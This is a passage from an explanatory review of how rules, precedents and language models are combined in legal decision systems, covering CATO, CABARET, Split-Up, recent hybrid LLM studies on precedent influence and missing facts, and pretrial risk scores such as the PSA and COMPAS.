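Horty's basic test assumes that past decisions are consistent with one another and that all of them count, but neither is true of a real collection of cases. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) adds the ranking of courts. A decision of the UK Supreme Court can bind the High Court, but not the reverse. A precedent can also lose its force if a court with the power to do so overrules it, or if the judges who made it ignored a binding precedent. A program that retrieves cases by their facts alone would miss both the ranking of courts and whether a precedent still has force.

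Researchers disagree about how to treat a decision that violates a higher court's precedent. In one earlier model, a single such decision prevented the whole collection of cases from forcing any result. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) instead allows courts to discard the faulty decision, but a lower court may not ignore it. This is closer to ordinary legal practice, and more useful, because large collections are bound to contain some mistakes.

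Rotolo and colleagues use defeasible deontic logic to handle conflicts. Like Lawsky's default logic, it lets a stronger rule defeat a weaker one, but it can also express obligations and permissions. Each precedent has its own small set of rules leading from the facts to the outcome, so nobody has to label a factor in advance as favouring one side.

For a new case, the method finds the most similar precedents. It measures similarity by counting the factual and legal conclusions that a precedent's rules give for both its own facts and those of the new case. If equally similar precedents support opposite outcomes, one side prevails only if it has a precedent with priority over its rival, for instance because a higher court decided it. If neither side has such a precedent, the case stays undecided.

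An agency could have the system defer undecided cases, passing each one to an adjudicator with the reason for deferring. The adjudicator would then receive the two conflicting precedents instead of an arbitrary choice between them. The weaker part of the method is the count, which gives every shared conclusion the same weight, so a precedent could rank as most similar and still differ on the one point that matters. Rotolo and colleagues mention that finer measures are possible. They illustrate their method with three invented cases and do not test it on real judgments.

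Horty's basic test also simplifies by going from the facts to the outcome in one step. Judges usually decide intermediate questions first, such as whether the cut was unreasonable, and only then whether there was good cause. In *Rule-based Classifier Models*, Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2026) let a precedent constrain each step separately. A court's finding on whether the cut was unreasonable could then guide later claims even if the worker in the precedent lost for another reason, such as failing to object.

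### Systems built for judges

Courts have put few of these ideas fully into practice. The Judge's Apprentice, a prototype for Israeli criminal courts, used past cases to help judges pass similar sentences for similar offences in two categories of crime. In *The Judge's Apprentice*, Hacohen-Kerner and Schild (1999) tested the prototype on 54 unrepresentative cases and report a "rather high success rate" where it found a very similar precedent. Most of the senior legal experts they consulted thought that judges could benefit from it.

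This evidence is weak. Judges probably need the least help in cases with a close precedent, and the test does not show how well the program would perform on an ordinary caseload. It also did not compare sentences that judges passed with and without the program.

In 2020 China's Supreme People's Court instructed judges to search for similar cases in certain disputes, including those with no clear rule and those going to a court's adjudication committee, a panel of senior judges. If a judge finds one of the "guiding cases" that the Supreme People's Court has selected, the judge should normally follow it. Other judgments are only for reference. In 2024 the Supreme People's Court opened a database of selected cases for judges to search.

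Little is known about whether these searches have made Chinese judgments more consistent. Comparing cases with and without a search would be misleading, because the duty applies mainly to difficult or disputed cases, in which judges are more likely to disagree anyway. A fairer test would be to introduce the search at different times in similar courts and compare how differently their judges decide matched cases. Researchers would also need to check whether the judgments were right.

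### Who chooses the factors?

Someone has to read each precedent and list its factors before any of these methods can be used. Bench-Capon points out that in CATO an analyst did this, and that the program never received the underlying facts. The analyst's choices can settle a case in advance. For instance, the factor "cut above 25 percent" is as rigid as a statutory threshold, so the welder's case would not bind the adjudicator if a worker had lost 24 percent of her pay.

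HYPO's dimensions partly avoid this problem because they can record degrees. Its dimension for security measures had eight levels, which CATO reduced to two factors, one for having some measures and one for having none. Factors are easier to compare, but whoever prepares the data decides where to draw the line, and the parties cannot contest that decision in their arguments.

The analyst also has to identify the court's reason, which judges do not always state clearly. If the analyst thought the court relied on the fact that the employer had singled out the welder, his case would no longer bind the adjudicator in the pay-cut claim. A list of factors can also be incomplete, because new disputes raise new considerations. If nobody has listed remote working as a factor, for example, a program cannot treat it as a reason to distinguish a case.

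Language models could take over much of this reading. According to *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues, 2025), Gray and colleagues used such models to identify known factors in case descriptions in 2023, discover new ones in 2024, and estimate the strength of factors in 2025.

Fungwacharakorn and colleagues do not prepare past cases in advance. They assign a language model to each past case to list which of the new case's factors appear in the text. A conventional program then works out the result from these lists. They tested this on invented credit-card applications with ten possible factors, such as a low income or a history of late payments. The method beat a single prompt containing all the cases only when the new application had many factors, and it performed poorly when there were few. Combining a language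 model with explicit reasoning therefore seems to help most in complicated cases, although applications written for an experiment are much tidier than judgments.

Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, looked for signs of CATO's 26 factors inside three small open language models. A model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers. Zhang and Ashley trained simple classifiers to tell from these numbers whether a passage contained a given factor. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random passage with the factor above a random one without it. The AUC was at least 0.998 for every factor, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

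These results are less impressive than they look, because a classifier that used only words and pairs of adjacent words did almost as well. The scores may therefore reflect the wording of a passage more than its legal meaning. The passages were also short, written by another language model, and usually about a single factor, whereas a real judgment can mix many factors over dozens of pages. A harder test would be to distinguish factors described in similar words. CATO, for instance, has one factor for information that a rival could have learned by disassembling a product and another for information that the rival did learn that way.

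### Past errors carried forward

An agency can also skip factors and show a language model similar decisions along with the written rules. The model may then repeat any mistakes in those decisions. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on refund, warranty and similar requests under paraphrased versions of nine public policies. They selected 65 close calls, requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied. With each request, they showed the model three past cases that were near-copies of the request with a few facts changed. They varied the recorded outcomes and the facts separately.

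In one example, an Airbnb guest asked for a refund because the hot water ran out after ten minutes. Without past cases, DeepSeek approved the request in three of six runs. Yao and colleagues then added three cases with weak claims, including one in which the guests had left the tap running for an hour. With those claims recorded as denied, DeepSeek denied the new request every time, but it approved the request every time when the researchers changed only the recorded outcomes to "approve". Under Horty's test, the tap case could not have forced a denial, because those guests' own fault counted against them and the new request has no such factor.

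The table gives the average effects in percentage points. The middle column shows how approvals changed when all three recorded outcomes were "approve" instead of "deny". The right-hand column shows how they changed when the past cases had no recorded outcome but their facts called for approval instead of denial.

| Model | Effect of "approve" outcomes | Effect of facts that call for approval |
|---|---|---|
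| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | −23.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | −22.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | −19.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | −27.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8 (not detected) | −12.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1 (not detected) | −27.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4 (not detected) | −19.0 |

Four of the seven models followed the recorded outcomes, but the larger Claude and GPT models did not. Warnings only partly reduced this effect. When Yao and colleagues told DeepSeek that past decisions might be wrong and that it should decide by the written criteria, the effect fell from 39 to 22 points.

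The precedent's facts affected every model in the opposite direction from what one might expect. Having only ten minutes of hot water looked like a minor inconvenience compared with having no water at all. A lawyer would instead reason that a precedent with stronger facts does not require approval of a weaker request, but is no reason to deny it either.

Yao and colleagues also had a keyword search choose the past cases from a store, as a working system would. When they reversed every stored outcome, DeepSeek's approvals shifted 25 points towards the wrong outcomes. The shift was still 16 points when they removed near-copies of the request from the store. They detected no such shift in Opus or Sol. However, even correctly recorded cases reduced those two models' agreement with human annotators, by 20 and 15 points respectively, compared with giving them no past cases.

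These figures probably overstate what would happen across an ordinary caseload, because the study used only close calls and mostly near-identical past cases. None of the requests was a court case, and the annotators' answers were judgements on questions that the policies usually left open. But close calls are where an adjudicator is most likely to want precedents. Before using its own system, an agency could run the same check by reversing the recorded outcomes of some past cases and counting how many new decisions change.

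## How are rules and past cases combined in one system?

A program that uses only rules cannot decide the pay-cut claim, because no rule defines "unreasonable". A program that uses only past cases can find the welder's claim and its outcome, but it cannot reliably infer that 20 weeks' work is a fixed minimum, or that a worker who never objected to the new terms loses however bad the cut was.

Cases also go out of date, and this is hard to notice. If the legislature raises the minimum from 20 weeks to 35, the stored claims will still include many workers who won with 30, and a program that only compares cases will keep approving such workers until enough new refusals build up. If the minimum is a rule, a coder changes one number. But courts shift the meaning of "good cause" one decision at a time, and it is impractical for a coder to rewrite the rules after every judgment. A hybrid system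 can use rules for the conditions with a settled meaning and cases for the others.

### Three arrangements

A rules-first system applies the rules and consults past cases only when it reaches a condition that no rule defines. In the pay-cut claim, it would check the 30 weeks, establish that the worker quit, and look for precedents only on the meaning of "unreasonable". This is the easiest arrangement to build and test, because cases can affect only the conditions that the coder left open. However, the system never looks at cases when the rules already give an answer, so it misses any unwritten exception that a court has read into a clearly worded rule.

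A cases-first system looks for a close precedent, then uses rules to check or adapt the earlier outcome. If it finds no similar case, it falls back on the rules. This approach suits fields where the statute leaves most of the decision open, such as sentencing. However, an outdated or mistaken precedent can set the outcome before any rule applies.

In an interleaved system, the rule-based and case-based parts can interrupt each other. The system might start with the rules, look up cases on one term, return to the rules with a wider reading of that term, and then search for a case that contradicts the result. Lawyers work in a similar way, but a program needs an extra component to decide which part runs next.

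### CABARET and the home office

Edwina Rissland, who had helped build HYPO, and David Skalak described the best-known interleaved system, CABARET, in 1991. They applied it to the US tax deduction for a home office. Put simply, the rules required taxpayers to use part of the home exclusively and regularly for business, for instance as their "principal place of business" or to meet clients. Employees also had to show that the arrangement was for their employer's convenience.

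CABARET has one reasoner for rules and another for cases, and each can work alone. A monitor tracks each reasoner and reports events in a shared vocabulary, for instance that only one of a rule's conditions is unmet. A controller then picks the next task using heuristics, or rules of thumb about how to argue. Some are simple, such as trying the other reasoner when one gets stuck, or checking one reasoner's conclusion against the other's. Others depend on whether the rule's conditions hold and which side the program is arguing for.

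| | Arguing that the rule applies | Arguing that it does not |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions hold | Confirm the result with similar cases in which the rule applied | Narrow the rule with cases that met the conditions and still lost |
| One condition fails | Broaden the rule with cases that won despite the same gap | Confirm the failure with similar cases that lost |

Their worked example is a real dispute, *Weissman v. Commissioner*. A philosophy professor at City College in New York did about 80 percent of his work in a home office, because the college gave him only a shared room. The tax authority refused the deduction on the ground that his principal place of business was the college. In outline, CABARET handles the case as follows:

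1. The rule reasoner tries to establish the deduction and finds that it is one condition short, "principal place of business".
2. The controller recognises a near miss. Since the program is arguing for the professor, it sets the case reasoner the task of broadening that condition.
3. The case reasoner retrieves *Drucker v. Commissioner*, in which opera musicians deducted the cost of practising at home although they performed at the opera house. The musicians and the professor both used the space heavily and needed it for their work.
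4. The program argues from this similarity that an employee's principal place of business can be somewhere other than the employer's premises.

To argue for the tax authority, the controller would instead confirm that the professor failed the condition, citing cases in which taxpayers lost on the same one. If the professor had met every condition, the controller would search for cases that narrow the rule, such as one in which a court refused the deduction to someone who satisfied the wording but worked at home purely by choice.

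The appeal court decided for the professor. This is weak evidence for the program, since the same court had decided *Drucker* only a year earlier.

The near-miss heuristic makes sense only for open-textured conditions, so someone must mark which conditions those are. A worker with 19 weeks' employment may fail only the 20-week minimum, but no precedent will help her, because "20" can't be read more broadly.

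The tax example also shows how much upkeep a hybrid needs. In 1993 the US Supreme Court set a new test for "principal place of business" in *Commissioner v. Soliman*, and in 1997 Congress widened the definition. Most employees have been unable to claim the deduction since 2018. A working version of CABARET would have needed new cases after the court's ruling and new rules after each change in the statute.

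### Split-Up

CABARET constructs arguments and leaves the decision to its user. Split-Up, an Australian program, predicts the percentage of a divorcing couple's property that a judge would award to each spouse. Stranieri and Zeleznikow (2000) explain in *Knowledge Discovery for Decision Support in Law* how they chose between rules and learning from cases for each part of the task.

Family law experts identified 94 variables relevant to the division. By the usual rules of thumb, learning from that many variables takes tens of thousands of examples. The team had 103, which they collected by reading Family Court judgments and recording the values by hand. These were unreported cases, ordinary decisions that did not change the law. Many lacked values for some variables, since a childless couple, for example, has none for the variables about children.

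Stranieri and Zeleznikow therefore broke the task into 35 small arguments, each with only a few variables. The years a couple were married and the years they lived together beforehand determine the length of the marriage. Each spouse's direct, indirect and homemaking contributions are combined with that length to determine their relative past contributions. Past contributions, future needs and the couple's wealth then determine the percentage. The team trained neural networks, programs that learn numerical weights from examples, for 20 of the arguments and wrote rules with the help of experts for the other 15.

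The method used for each argument depended on whether its terms were open-textured or well defined, and on whether the task was bounded, meaning that experts believed they could list nearly all the relevant factors.

| | Bounded | Unbounded |
|---|---|---|
| Well defined | Write rules | Do not learn from cases |
| Open-textured | Learn from past cases | Do not learn from cases |

The experts considered the property split open-textured because judges have so much freedom in weighing the factors, but they also considered it fairly bounded. They considered child custody unbounded. A program trained on custody cases would learn weights for the factors someone had listed, but the next child's case might depend on a factor that was not on the list.

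This test is still useful because an agency can apply it before spending anything on software. Its weakness is that "bounded" reflects what experts believe about their own knowledge. They may overlook a factor that judges weigh without mentioning it, and a program trained on written judgments would miss it too.

Split-Up structures its explanations using the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of everyday argument, in which a warrant justifies moving from data to a claim. In the final argument, the claim is that the husband will probably receive a certain percentage. The data are his contributions and resources relative to his wife's, and the couple's wealth. Split-Up cites sections of the statute and leading cases to show why these facts are relevant, and cites the network's training on 103 cases to justify the step from the facts to the percentage.

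That last reason explains little. A husband can learn why his contributions matter and that a network was trained on similar marriages, but not why he should get 55 percent instead of 60. The 15 rule-based arguments give a better explanation, because he could follow each step.

The judgments also contradicted one another, with similar marriages leading to different splits. Stranieri and Zeleznikow expected this because judges may lawfully weigh the same factors differently. The researchers still removed cases that the experts considered wrong. Some of these may have been real errors, but others may have been lawful decisions that the experts disliked. If lawful decisions were removed, the program's predictions would make the courts look more uniform than they are.

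The team evaluated Split-Up by comparing its predictions with written judgments and with the predictions of eight lawyers who received the facts of the same three cases. They conclude that it performed well and that users accepted it, but the paper gives no scores. They also report that it sometimes reached conclusions "quite at odds" with the lawyers', probably because of the small training set. Three cases are too few to estimate an error rate, and a system that agrees with lawyers may still disagree with the court.

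### Predicting in two stages

A person had to read every judgment before Split-Up's networks could learn from it. Two-stage models, a subject of the 2020 XAILA workshop on explainable AI in law, automate this reading. In the first stage, a model identifies the legally meaningful features in the text of a case, such as "the employer singled the worker out". In the second, another program predicts the outcome from those features alone.

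A one-stage model predicts the outcome directly from the words, so it can score well by relying on irrelevant ones. If most claims from one town happened to fail, the town's name would count against the next claimant who lived there. A two-stage model cannot use the name unless someone has made it a feature. An adjudicator can also check the features and correct errors before the model makes its prediction.

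However, errors in reading the file add up. If a model identifies each of ten features correctly 95 percent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all ten right in only about 60 percent of cases. Many of those mistakes will not change the outcome, but some will. The features also explain only the second stage. They show why the claim failed given the model's reading of the file, but that reading may be as hard to explain as before.

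Where the law supplies the rules, the second stage can be a rule engine that applies them to the information the model has extracted, instead of a system that learns from cases. Most recent hybrids are built this way.

### Joining language models to rules

Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026) catalogue thirteen ways of joining a language model to a rule engine in *Hybrid AI Patterns*. They drew most of them from applications of their own engine, FrameX, at the University of St. Gallen. In all thirteen, rules control how the model is used. One rule triggers a request to the model, the software stores the reply with its date and source, and another rule determines whether the reply is accepted. The table shows four patterns with measurements.

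| Pattern | Division of work | Model alone | Model with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model as Sensor | Model extracts facts from documents; rules accept them and draw conclusions | 0 of 6 complete lists correct | 10 of 10 questions correct |
| Rules Steer the Model | Rules choose each question; model phrases it and judges the reply | 31 of 60 runs correct with 96 questions | All 770 runs correct, with 4 to 96 questions |
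| Model as Translator | Model turns a question into a query and the result into prose | 12 of 12 runs correct, at 0.28 cents each | 0.72 cents each |
| Fail-Safe Union | The stricter verdict of model and rules prevails | Paid 178 of 300 invoices it should have refused | Paid none of the 300 |

The Sensor pattern suits an agency that reads many documents. The model must support every fact with a quotation, the software checks that the quotation occurs in the document, and a rule rejects the fact if it does not. In the test, which covered 376 documents from 100 agreements, the model alone handled single decisions and four-step chains of reasoning correctly, but failed when it had to list every agreement that met some condition. The quotation check cannot catch a model that quotes a real sentence but misreads it. With a small open model, the check lowered accuracy from 60 percent for the model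 alone to 45 percent by rejecting correct facts that the model had quoted badly.

Steering made the most difference in long interviews. When one model both asked the questions and applied the rules, its accuracy fell as the list grew, and 45 of its 50 errors in the two longest versions were unsafe. But these were synthetic interviews governed by explicit rules, which gives a large advantage to a program that executes such rules. In a test with 14 simulated callers to a telephone triage line, the model alone did better at first, with 274 of 280 runs correct against 243 for the hybrid. The recorded verdicts showed that the hybrid's errors had a single cause, in the component that judged callers' replies. After this was corrected, the hybrid got 278 of 280 runs right, and 199 of 200 with new callers, level with the model alone.

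In the triage example, the rules did not make the final system more accurate than the model, but they made its mistakes traceable enough to fix. This suggests an argument for hybrids that their builders don't usually lead with. An agency that has to explain a wrong decision may value being able to trace the mistake, even when accuracy is equal.

The invoice figures come from a programming contest entry that Handschuh and colleagues did not rerun. Rules alone let through 89 of the 300 bad invoices. Combining them with the model caught all 300, so the rules and the model missed different invoices. On another 600 bad invoices, run before the developers had added some of the checks, the combination let through 29. It also held up 7 of 200 legitimate invoices, while the model alone held up 2. This design would be dangerous for benefit claims, because wrongly refusing a claimant can do as much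 harm as wrongly paying one. Handschuh and colleagues advise against it where both kinds of error are serious.

Another pattern, Critique and Repair, sends a faulty reply back to the model with the reason it was rejected. In one test, models corrected a faulty draft rule at the first request in 5 of 10 attempts when the message was "expected ';'", and in 10 of 10 when the message named the fix. Handschuh and colleagues have not yet measured the pattern that courts and agencies may want most, in which rules decide the cases they cover and pass the others on.

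### A Dutch insolvency model

None of those tests required the model to interpret an open-textured legal term from precedents. *Machina Pauliana* (Boven, Behnke and Graus, 2026) describes a system that does this. Under Article 42 of the Dutch Bankruptcy Act, the insolvency practitioner who takes over a bankrupt's estate can cancel transactions that harmed the creditors. In the paper's example, a director sells himself the company car a few months before the bankruptcy and pays by cancelling a loan he claims to have made to the company.

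The practitioner must show that the transaction was a voluntary legal act, that it harmed the creditors, and that the debtor knew or should have known it would. Unless the transaction was a gift, the practitioner must also show that the other party knew or should have known this. The law presumes this knowledge for certain transactions made in the year before the bankruptcy.

Boven and colleagues wrote these conditions by hand in Catala, the programming language for legislation, with help from an insolvency practitioner and a legal scholar. A language model extracts the plain facts, such as the dates. Three other routines determine whether the act was voluntary, whether it harmed creditors and who knew what. Each can use a collection of 846 Dutch judgments. The Catala program then combines the answers into a verdict.

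Unlike ordinary retrieval by similarity, the search gives each routine only judgments that ruled on the condition it has to decide. If a retrieved case also went to another court, the system adds that court's decision, so that a ruling overturned on appeal does not appear by itself.

Boven and colleagues tested the system on ten cases with three language models and compared its verdicts with the courts'. They also varied the number of judgments retrieved.

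| Model | Correct verdicts with no judgments | With 5 | With 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7 of 10 | 7 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 of 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 6 of 10 | 6 | 6 |

Retrieval made no clear difference to the verdicts, but it gave the reasons a basis that a lawyer could check. In one case, GPT-5.5 cited a judgment that the court had also cited. The models did worst on knowledge. Boven and colleagues scored each routine by F1, which combines the share of its positive findings that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds, on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores were 0.75 or more for voluntariness and harm, but no higher than 0.25 for knowledge.

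One case shows both the value and the limits of the rules. Mistral wrongly placed a 2005 transaction within a year of a 2009 bankruptcy. The Catala program compared the dates and did not apply the presumption of knowledge, so the mistake did not affect the result. But it remained in Mistral's written explanation, where a reader would have seen a reason that the system had not used. The system's verdict was wrong anyway, because all three models classed the debtor's knowledge as unproven. The court had treated it as established because nobody had disputed it well enough.

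In another case, Gemini and GPT-5.5 cited the same precedent but reached opposite conclusions. A payment had passed through the debtor to a third party. Gemini followed the precedent and found that the payment harmed the creditors. GPT-5.5 distinguished the precedent because the payment corrected a bank's mistake, and the court agreed. Finding the right precedent therefore did not settle whether it applied, which is the question Horty's test addresses.

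Ten cases are too few to rank the models. Most came from a journal that publishes legally interesting disputes, so they were harder than routine cases, and a verdict that differed from the court's could still have been arguable. More importantly, Boven and colleagues did not test a language model without the Catala rules, so their results do not show whether the rules improved the verdicts.

### When facts are missing

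These systems need the relevant facts, which many files do not contain. A rule engine stops when a fact is missing, but a language model often produces a decision anyway. Afane and colleagues measured how often language models do this.

Researchers with access to Colorado's training materials wrote 250 questions about unemployment benefit. They left out between one and four facts needed for the decision in 56 percent of the questions, so the correct answer to those was "inconclusive". They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 and NotebookLM, Google's tool for questioning uploaded documents. All received the same statutes and official guidance through retrieval-augmented generation, which gives a language model passages fetched from a document collection to base its answer on.

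With a standard prompt, the four systems answered 84 to 90 percent of the complete questions correctly, but on average only 15 percent of the inconclusive ones. Questions with one missing fact were the hardest, and Sonnet and NotebookLM identified just 7 percent of them as inconclusive. Sonnet's mistakes mostly went against claimants. It classified the claimant as ineligible in 94 of the 139 inconclusive cases, although none of those cases contained a disqualifying fact.

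Part of this failure comes from the prompt, which called for a "clear determination" and did not mention that the facts might be insufficient. Afane and colleagues then told three of the systems to check each statutory requirement and to answer "inconclusive" when critical information was missing. All three improved on the inconclusive questions, but GPT 5.2 also began to withhold decisions in clear cases.

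The group's own method, SPEC, has the system list what it needs to know before it may decide. It retrieves the relevant law and guidance, and then three separate calls to a language model follow:

1. One call turns the guidance into a checklist of statutory requirements, considerations and principles from case law. It may not assess the claim.
2. Another compares the checklist with the facts. It marks each item as satisfied, with a quotation, or as unaddressed, and judges whether each gap could affect the outcome.
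3. A supervising call reviews both results and can overturn them. If a critical gap remains, the system answers "inconclusive" and names the missing facts. Otherwise it decides.

The system accepts what the file states unless something else in the file contradicts it. If the file does not answer a question, the system does not assume the answer is no. If the worker and the employer disagree on a decisive point, the system treats the disagreement as a gap in the file.

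| System | Complete questions | Inconclusive questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, standard prompt | 84% | 8% | 42% |
| Gemini 3, standard prompt | 90% | 15% | 48% |
| GPT 5.2, standard prompt | 85% | 30% | 54% |
| NotebookLM, standard prompt | 90% | 8% | 44% |
| Sonnet 4.5, detailed instructions | 90% | 44% | 64% |
| Gemini 3, detailed instructions | 88% | 65% | 75% |
| GPT 5.2, detailed instructions | 68% | 90% | 80% |
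| SPEC, using Sonnet 4.5 | 89% | 89% | 89% |

SPEC is most fairly compared with Sonnet given detailed instructions, because both use the same model. SPEC doubled the accuracy on inconclusive questions, from 44 to 89 percent, and was almost as accurate on complete ones. Separating the tasks improved overall accuracy, which fell to 78 percent when a single call did all three and to 77 percent without an independent supervisor.

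Other ways of making a model reason more carefully helped less. Afane and colleagues tried five on GPT 5.2, including step-by-step reasoning and debate among several copies of the model, and overall accuracy was between 61 and 71 percent. Adding instructions to look for gaps raised accuracy on inconclusive questions to between 84 and 96 percent, but lowered it on complete ones to between 50 and 74 percent.

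Overall accuracy depends heavily on the mix of questions. A program that always answered "inconclusive" would score 56 percent on this benchmark, higher than any of the four systems with the standard prompt. Afane and colleagues point out that real adjudicators in another study sought more facts in 87 percent of claims, and they expect SPEC's advantage to be even larger in practice. Their figures support this for the standard prompts but not for the most cautious systems. If 87 percent of the questions were inconclusive and accuracy on each type stayed the same, SPEC would still score 89 percent, but GPT 5.2 with detailed instructions would rise from 80 to about 87. An agency should therefore look at accuracy on each type of question separately, because a premature decision can cost a claimant money, while a needless deferral takes up staff time and delays the payment.

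The three named models date from late 2025, and Afane and colleagues did not test any of their successors, so the 15 percent figure may not apply to the models on sale in late 2026. The group has published its questions, so anyone can run them on a newer model, but the official guidance that the systems consulted remains confidential.

Real files are also messier than the benchmark. Afane and colleagues created its gaps by deleting facts from complete scenarios, but a real claimant may give a vague answer or not know which facts matter. They did not test the method with adjudicators, and it costs more to run than a single prompt.

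### The pay-cut claim in a hybrid system

A system that combined these methods could handle the pay-cut claim from start to finish. Suppose the file contains only the 30 weeks' work, the old and new pay, the local rate for the job, and the employer's statement that it cut pay because of budget constraints. The worker quit within a week. A language model extracts these facts from the file, and a rule engine checks each condition.

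| Condition | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least 20 weeks' work | Rule | Met |
| Worker did not quit | Rule | Not met, so she needs good cause |
| Employer cut her pay | Rule | Met |
| Cut was unreasonable | Precedents | Depends on whether colleagues accepted the same cut |
| She objected and did not accept the new terms | Rule | Not in the file |

On "unreasonable", the system consults the invented precedents from the earlier example. The welder's case binds the adjudicator unless this employer has a factor on its side that was absent there, such as the colleagues' acceptance of the cut. (Assume that the agency's own figures on the local economy favour neither side.)

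The system then identifies two missing facts and drafts a question about each. The question for the worker is whether she objected before she quit. Leaving within a week suggests that she did, but this is not in the file. The question for the employer is whose pay the employer cut and whether the others accepted the cut.

The system does not need the employer's accounts. The welder's employer was losing money too, so that case binds whatever the accounts show. A checklist based on the guidance alone would have included the employer's finances. The precedents shorten the list by showing which facts could still affect the result.

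Suppose the worker produces an email in which she objected, and the employer replies that it cut only her pay. The system can propose that she is eligible, citing the rule and the welder's case as reasons. If the employer replies instead that ten colleagues accepted the same cut, no precedent decides the claim. The system leaves the decision to the adjudicator and provides the welder's case along with the one factor that distinguishes it.

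The adjudicator still has to check how the language model read the file. If the model compared her new pay with the rate for a different job, for example, the reasoning after that would be valid but based on a wrong fact.

### When a hybrid is not worth its cost

Many tasks need only one method. A child-support formula gives a result without any precedents, so a case-based component would only add maintenance. In a field that is unbounded in Stranieri and Zeleznikow's sense, neither rules nor learned weights will capture the decision, and a search tool that finds similar cases for a person to read is probably the better choice.

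A language model alone may also be enough when someone asks a few simple questions about a short file. In the five-document test by Handschuh and colleagues, the model made no mistakes and cost less than half as much as the hybrid. For the larger collection of agreements, extracting the facts for the hybrid cost 43.6 cents once, while the model alone cost 1.2 cents per question. On running costs, the hybrid would become cheaper only after about 36 questions, but the model alone could not produce the complete lists at any price tested.

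These sums leave out the larger expense of having lawyers and programmers write the rules, prepare the cases, and revise both when the law changes. An agency with thousands of similar claims a year can spread that cost across them, but a court that sees a type of dispute twice a year cannot.

Before paying for a hybrid system, an agency should test a plain language model on the same files, with clear instructions to flag missing facts. In Afane and colleagues' experiment, instructions alone raised the average score on inconclusive questions from 18 to 66 percent for the three systems that received them. A more complicated system is justified only if it does better than the plain model with such instructions.

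## How are risk scores built, and do they predict better than judges?

A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial must estimate what the defendant will do, whereas the adjudicator in the pay-cut claim judges something that has already happened. Rules and precedents help little with that estimate, so many American courts use risk scores, which researchers develop from the records of earlier defendants.

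### From nine facts to a recommendation

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the pretrial tool that Kentucky uses, was built from court records. According to *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment*, its developers began with 1,515,051 cases and kept the 746,525 in which a court released the defendant before trial. They then searched 960 possible risk factors for the strongest predictors and chose nine. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the factors' weights seem to come from logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, and that the developers rounded them to whole numbers.

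The points appear in *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, which supports the tool's users. The PSA predicts whether a defendant will miss a hearing and prompt a warrant, whether police will arrest the defendant for anything during release, and whether they will do so for a violent offence. The first two predictions are scores from 1 to 6. The third is a "violence flag", which is either present or absent.

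In a hypothetical case, police arrest a 22-year-old man for fraud. He already has another charge pending. His one earlier conviction, for a misdemeanour (a minor offence), led to two months in jail, and he missed a hearing last year.

| Fact | Missing court | New arrest | Violence flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Current charge not violent | – | – | 0 |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
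| Misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No felony conviction | – | 0 | – |
| No violent conviction | – | 0 | 0 |
| One missed hearing in the past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
| No older missed hearing | 0 | – | – |
| Past jail sentence | – | 2 | – |
| **Points** | **4** | **9** | **2** |
| **Result** | **4 out of 6** | **6 out of 6** | **No flag** |

Much of what reaches the judge as a risk assessment is local policy, because each state or county writes its own matrix matching pairs of scores to recommendations. Under the matrix of Tuolumne County (2024), in California, he would get Level 4, the strictest form of release, with monthly in-person check-ins and, if the court orders it, electronic monitoring. Under New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024), the same scores lead to "No Release Recommended", assuming that his fraud charge is serious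 enough for the state to allow detention. Yet *Promoting Success*, the official guidance from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, states that a matrix should never include detention.

Small differences can also change the recommendation. If police had arrested the same man just after his 23rd birthday, he would have had two fewer points and a new-arrest score of 5. New Jersey would then have recommended release, with a phone call and a meeting every other week.

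### COMPAS, a score with a secret formula

Anyone who knows the man's record can repeat this calculation. If the pending charge turned out to be a clerical error, his lawyer could show that removing it lowers his new-arrest score from 6 to 4. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) requires courts to show the result for each factor on every report, which makes this easier.

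Courts use COMPAS, a commercial tool, to estimate the risk of reoffending. Its owner, Equivant (formerly Northpointe), publishes little about how it works. *Pretrial Assessments*, from NAPSA, the national association of pretrial agencies, quotes researchers who complain that the company refuses to share the tool's factors, weights and detailed validations. The Wisconsin case of a defendant named Loomis was partly about this secrecy.

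The hidden COMPAS formula is probably not very sophisticated. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite attempts to reconstruct it that suggest something close to a weighted sum, like the PSA. They found only one machine-learning tool in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Studies disagree about whether machine learning predicts crime better than older methods. One likely reason is that courts record only a few facts about each defendant, such as age and past convictions, whereas complex models gain most from rich data such as images or text.

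### Why accuracy misleads

Counting how often a risk score is right is a poor way to judge it when the outcome is rare. *Evidence to Move Forward* (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026) tested the PSA on 7,077 people in Multnomah County, Oregon. Police later arrested about 6 percent of them for a violent offence. A program that predicted no such arrest for anyone would have been right about 94 percent of the time, but it would have identified none of the people who were arrested.

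The PSA's violence flag is less accurate than that program. Of the 485 people with a flag, 10.1 percent had a new violent arrest, compared with 5.8 percent of the 6,592 without one. Used as a prediction, the flag would have been right about 88 percent of the time, but it would have identified only about one in nine of the people who had a new violent arrest.

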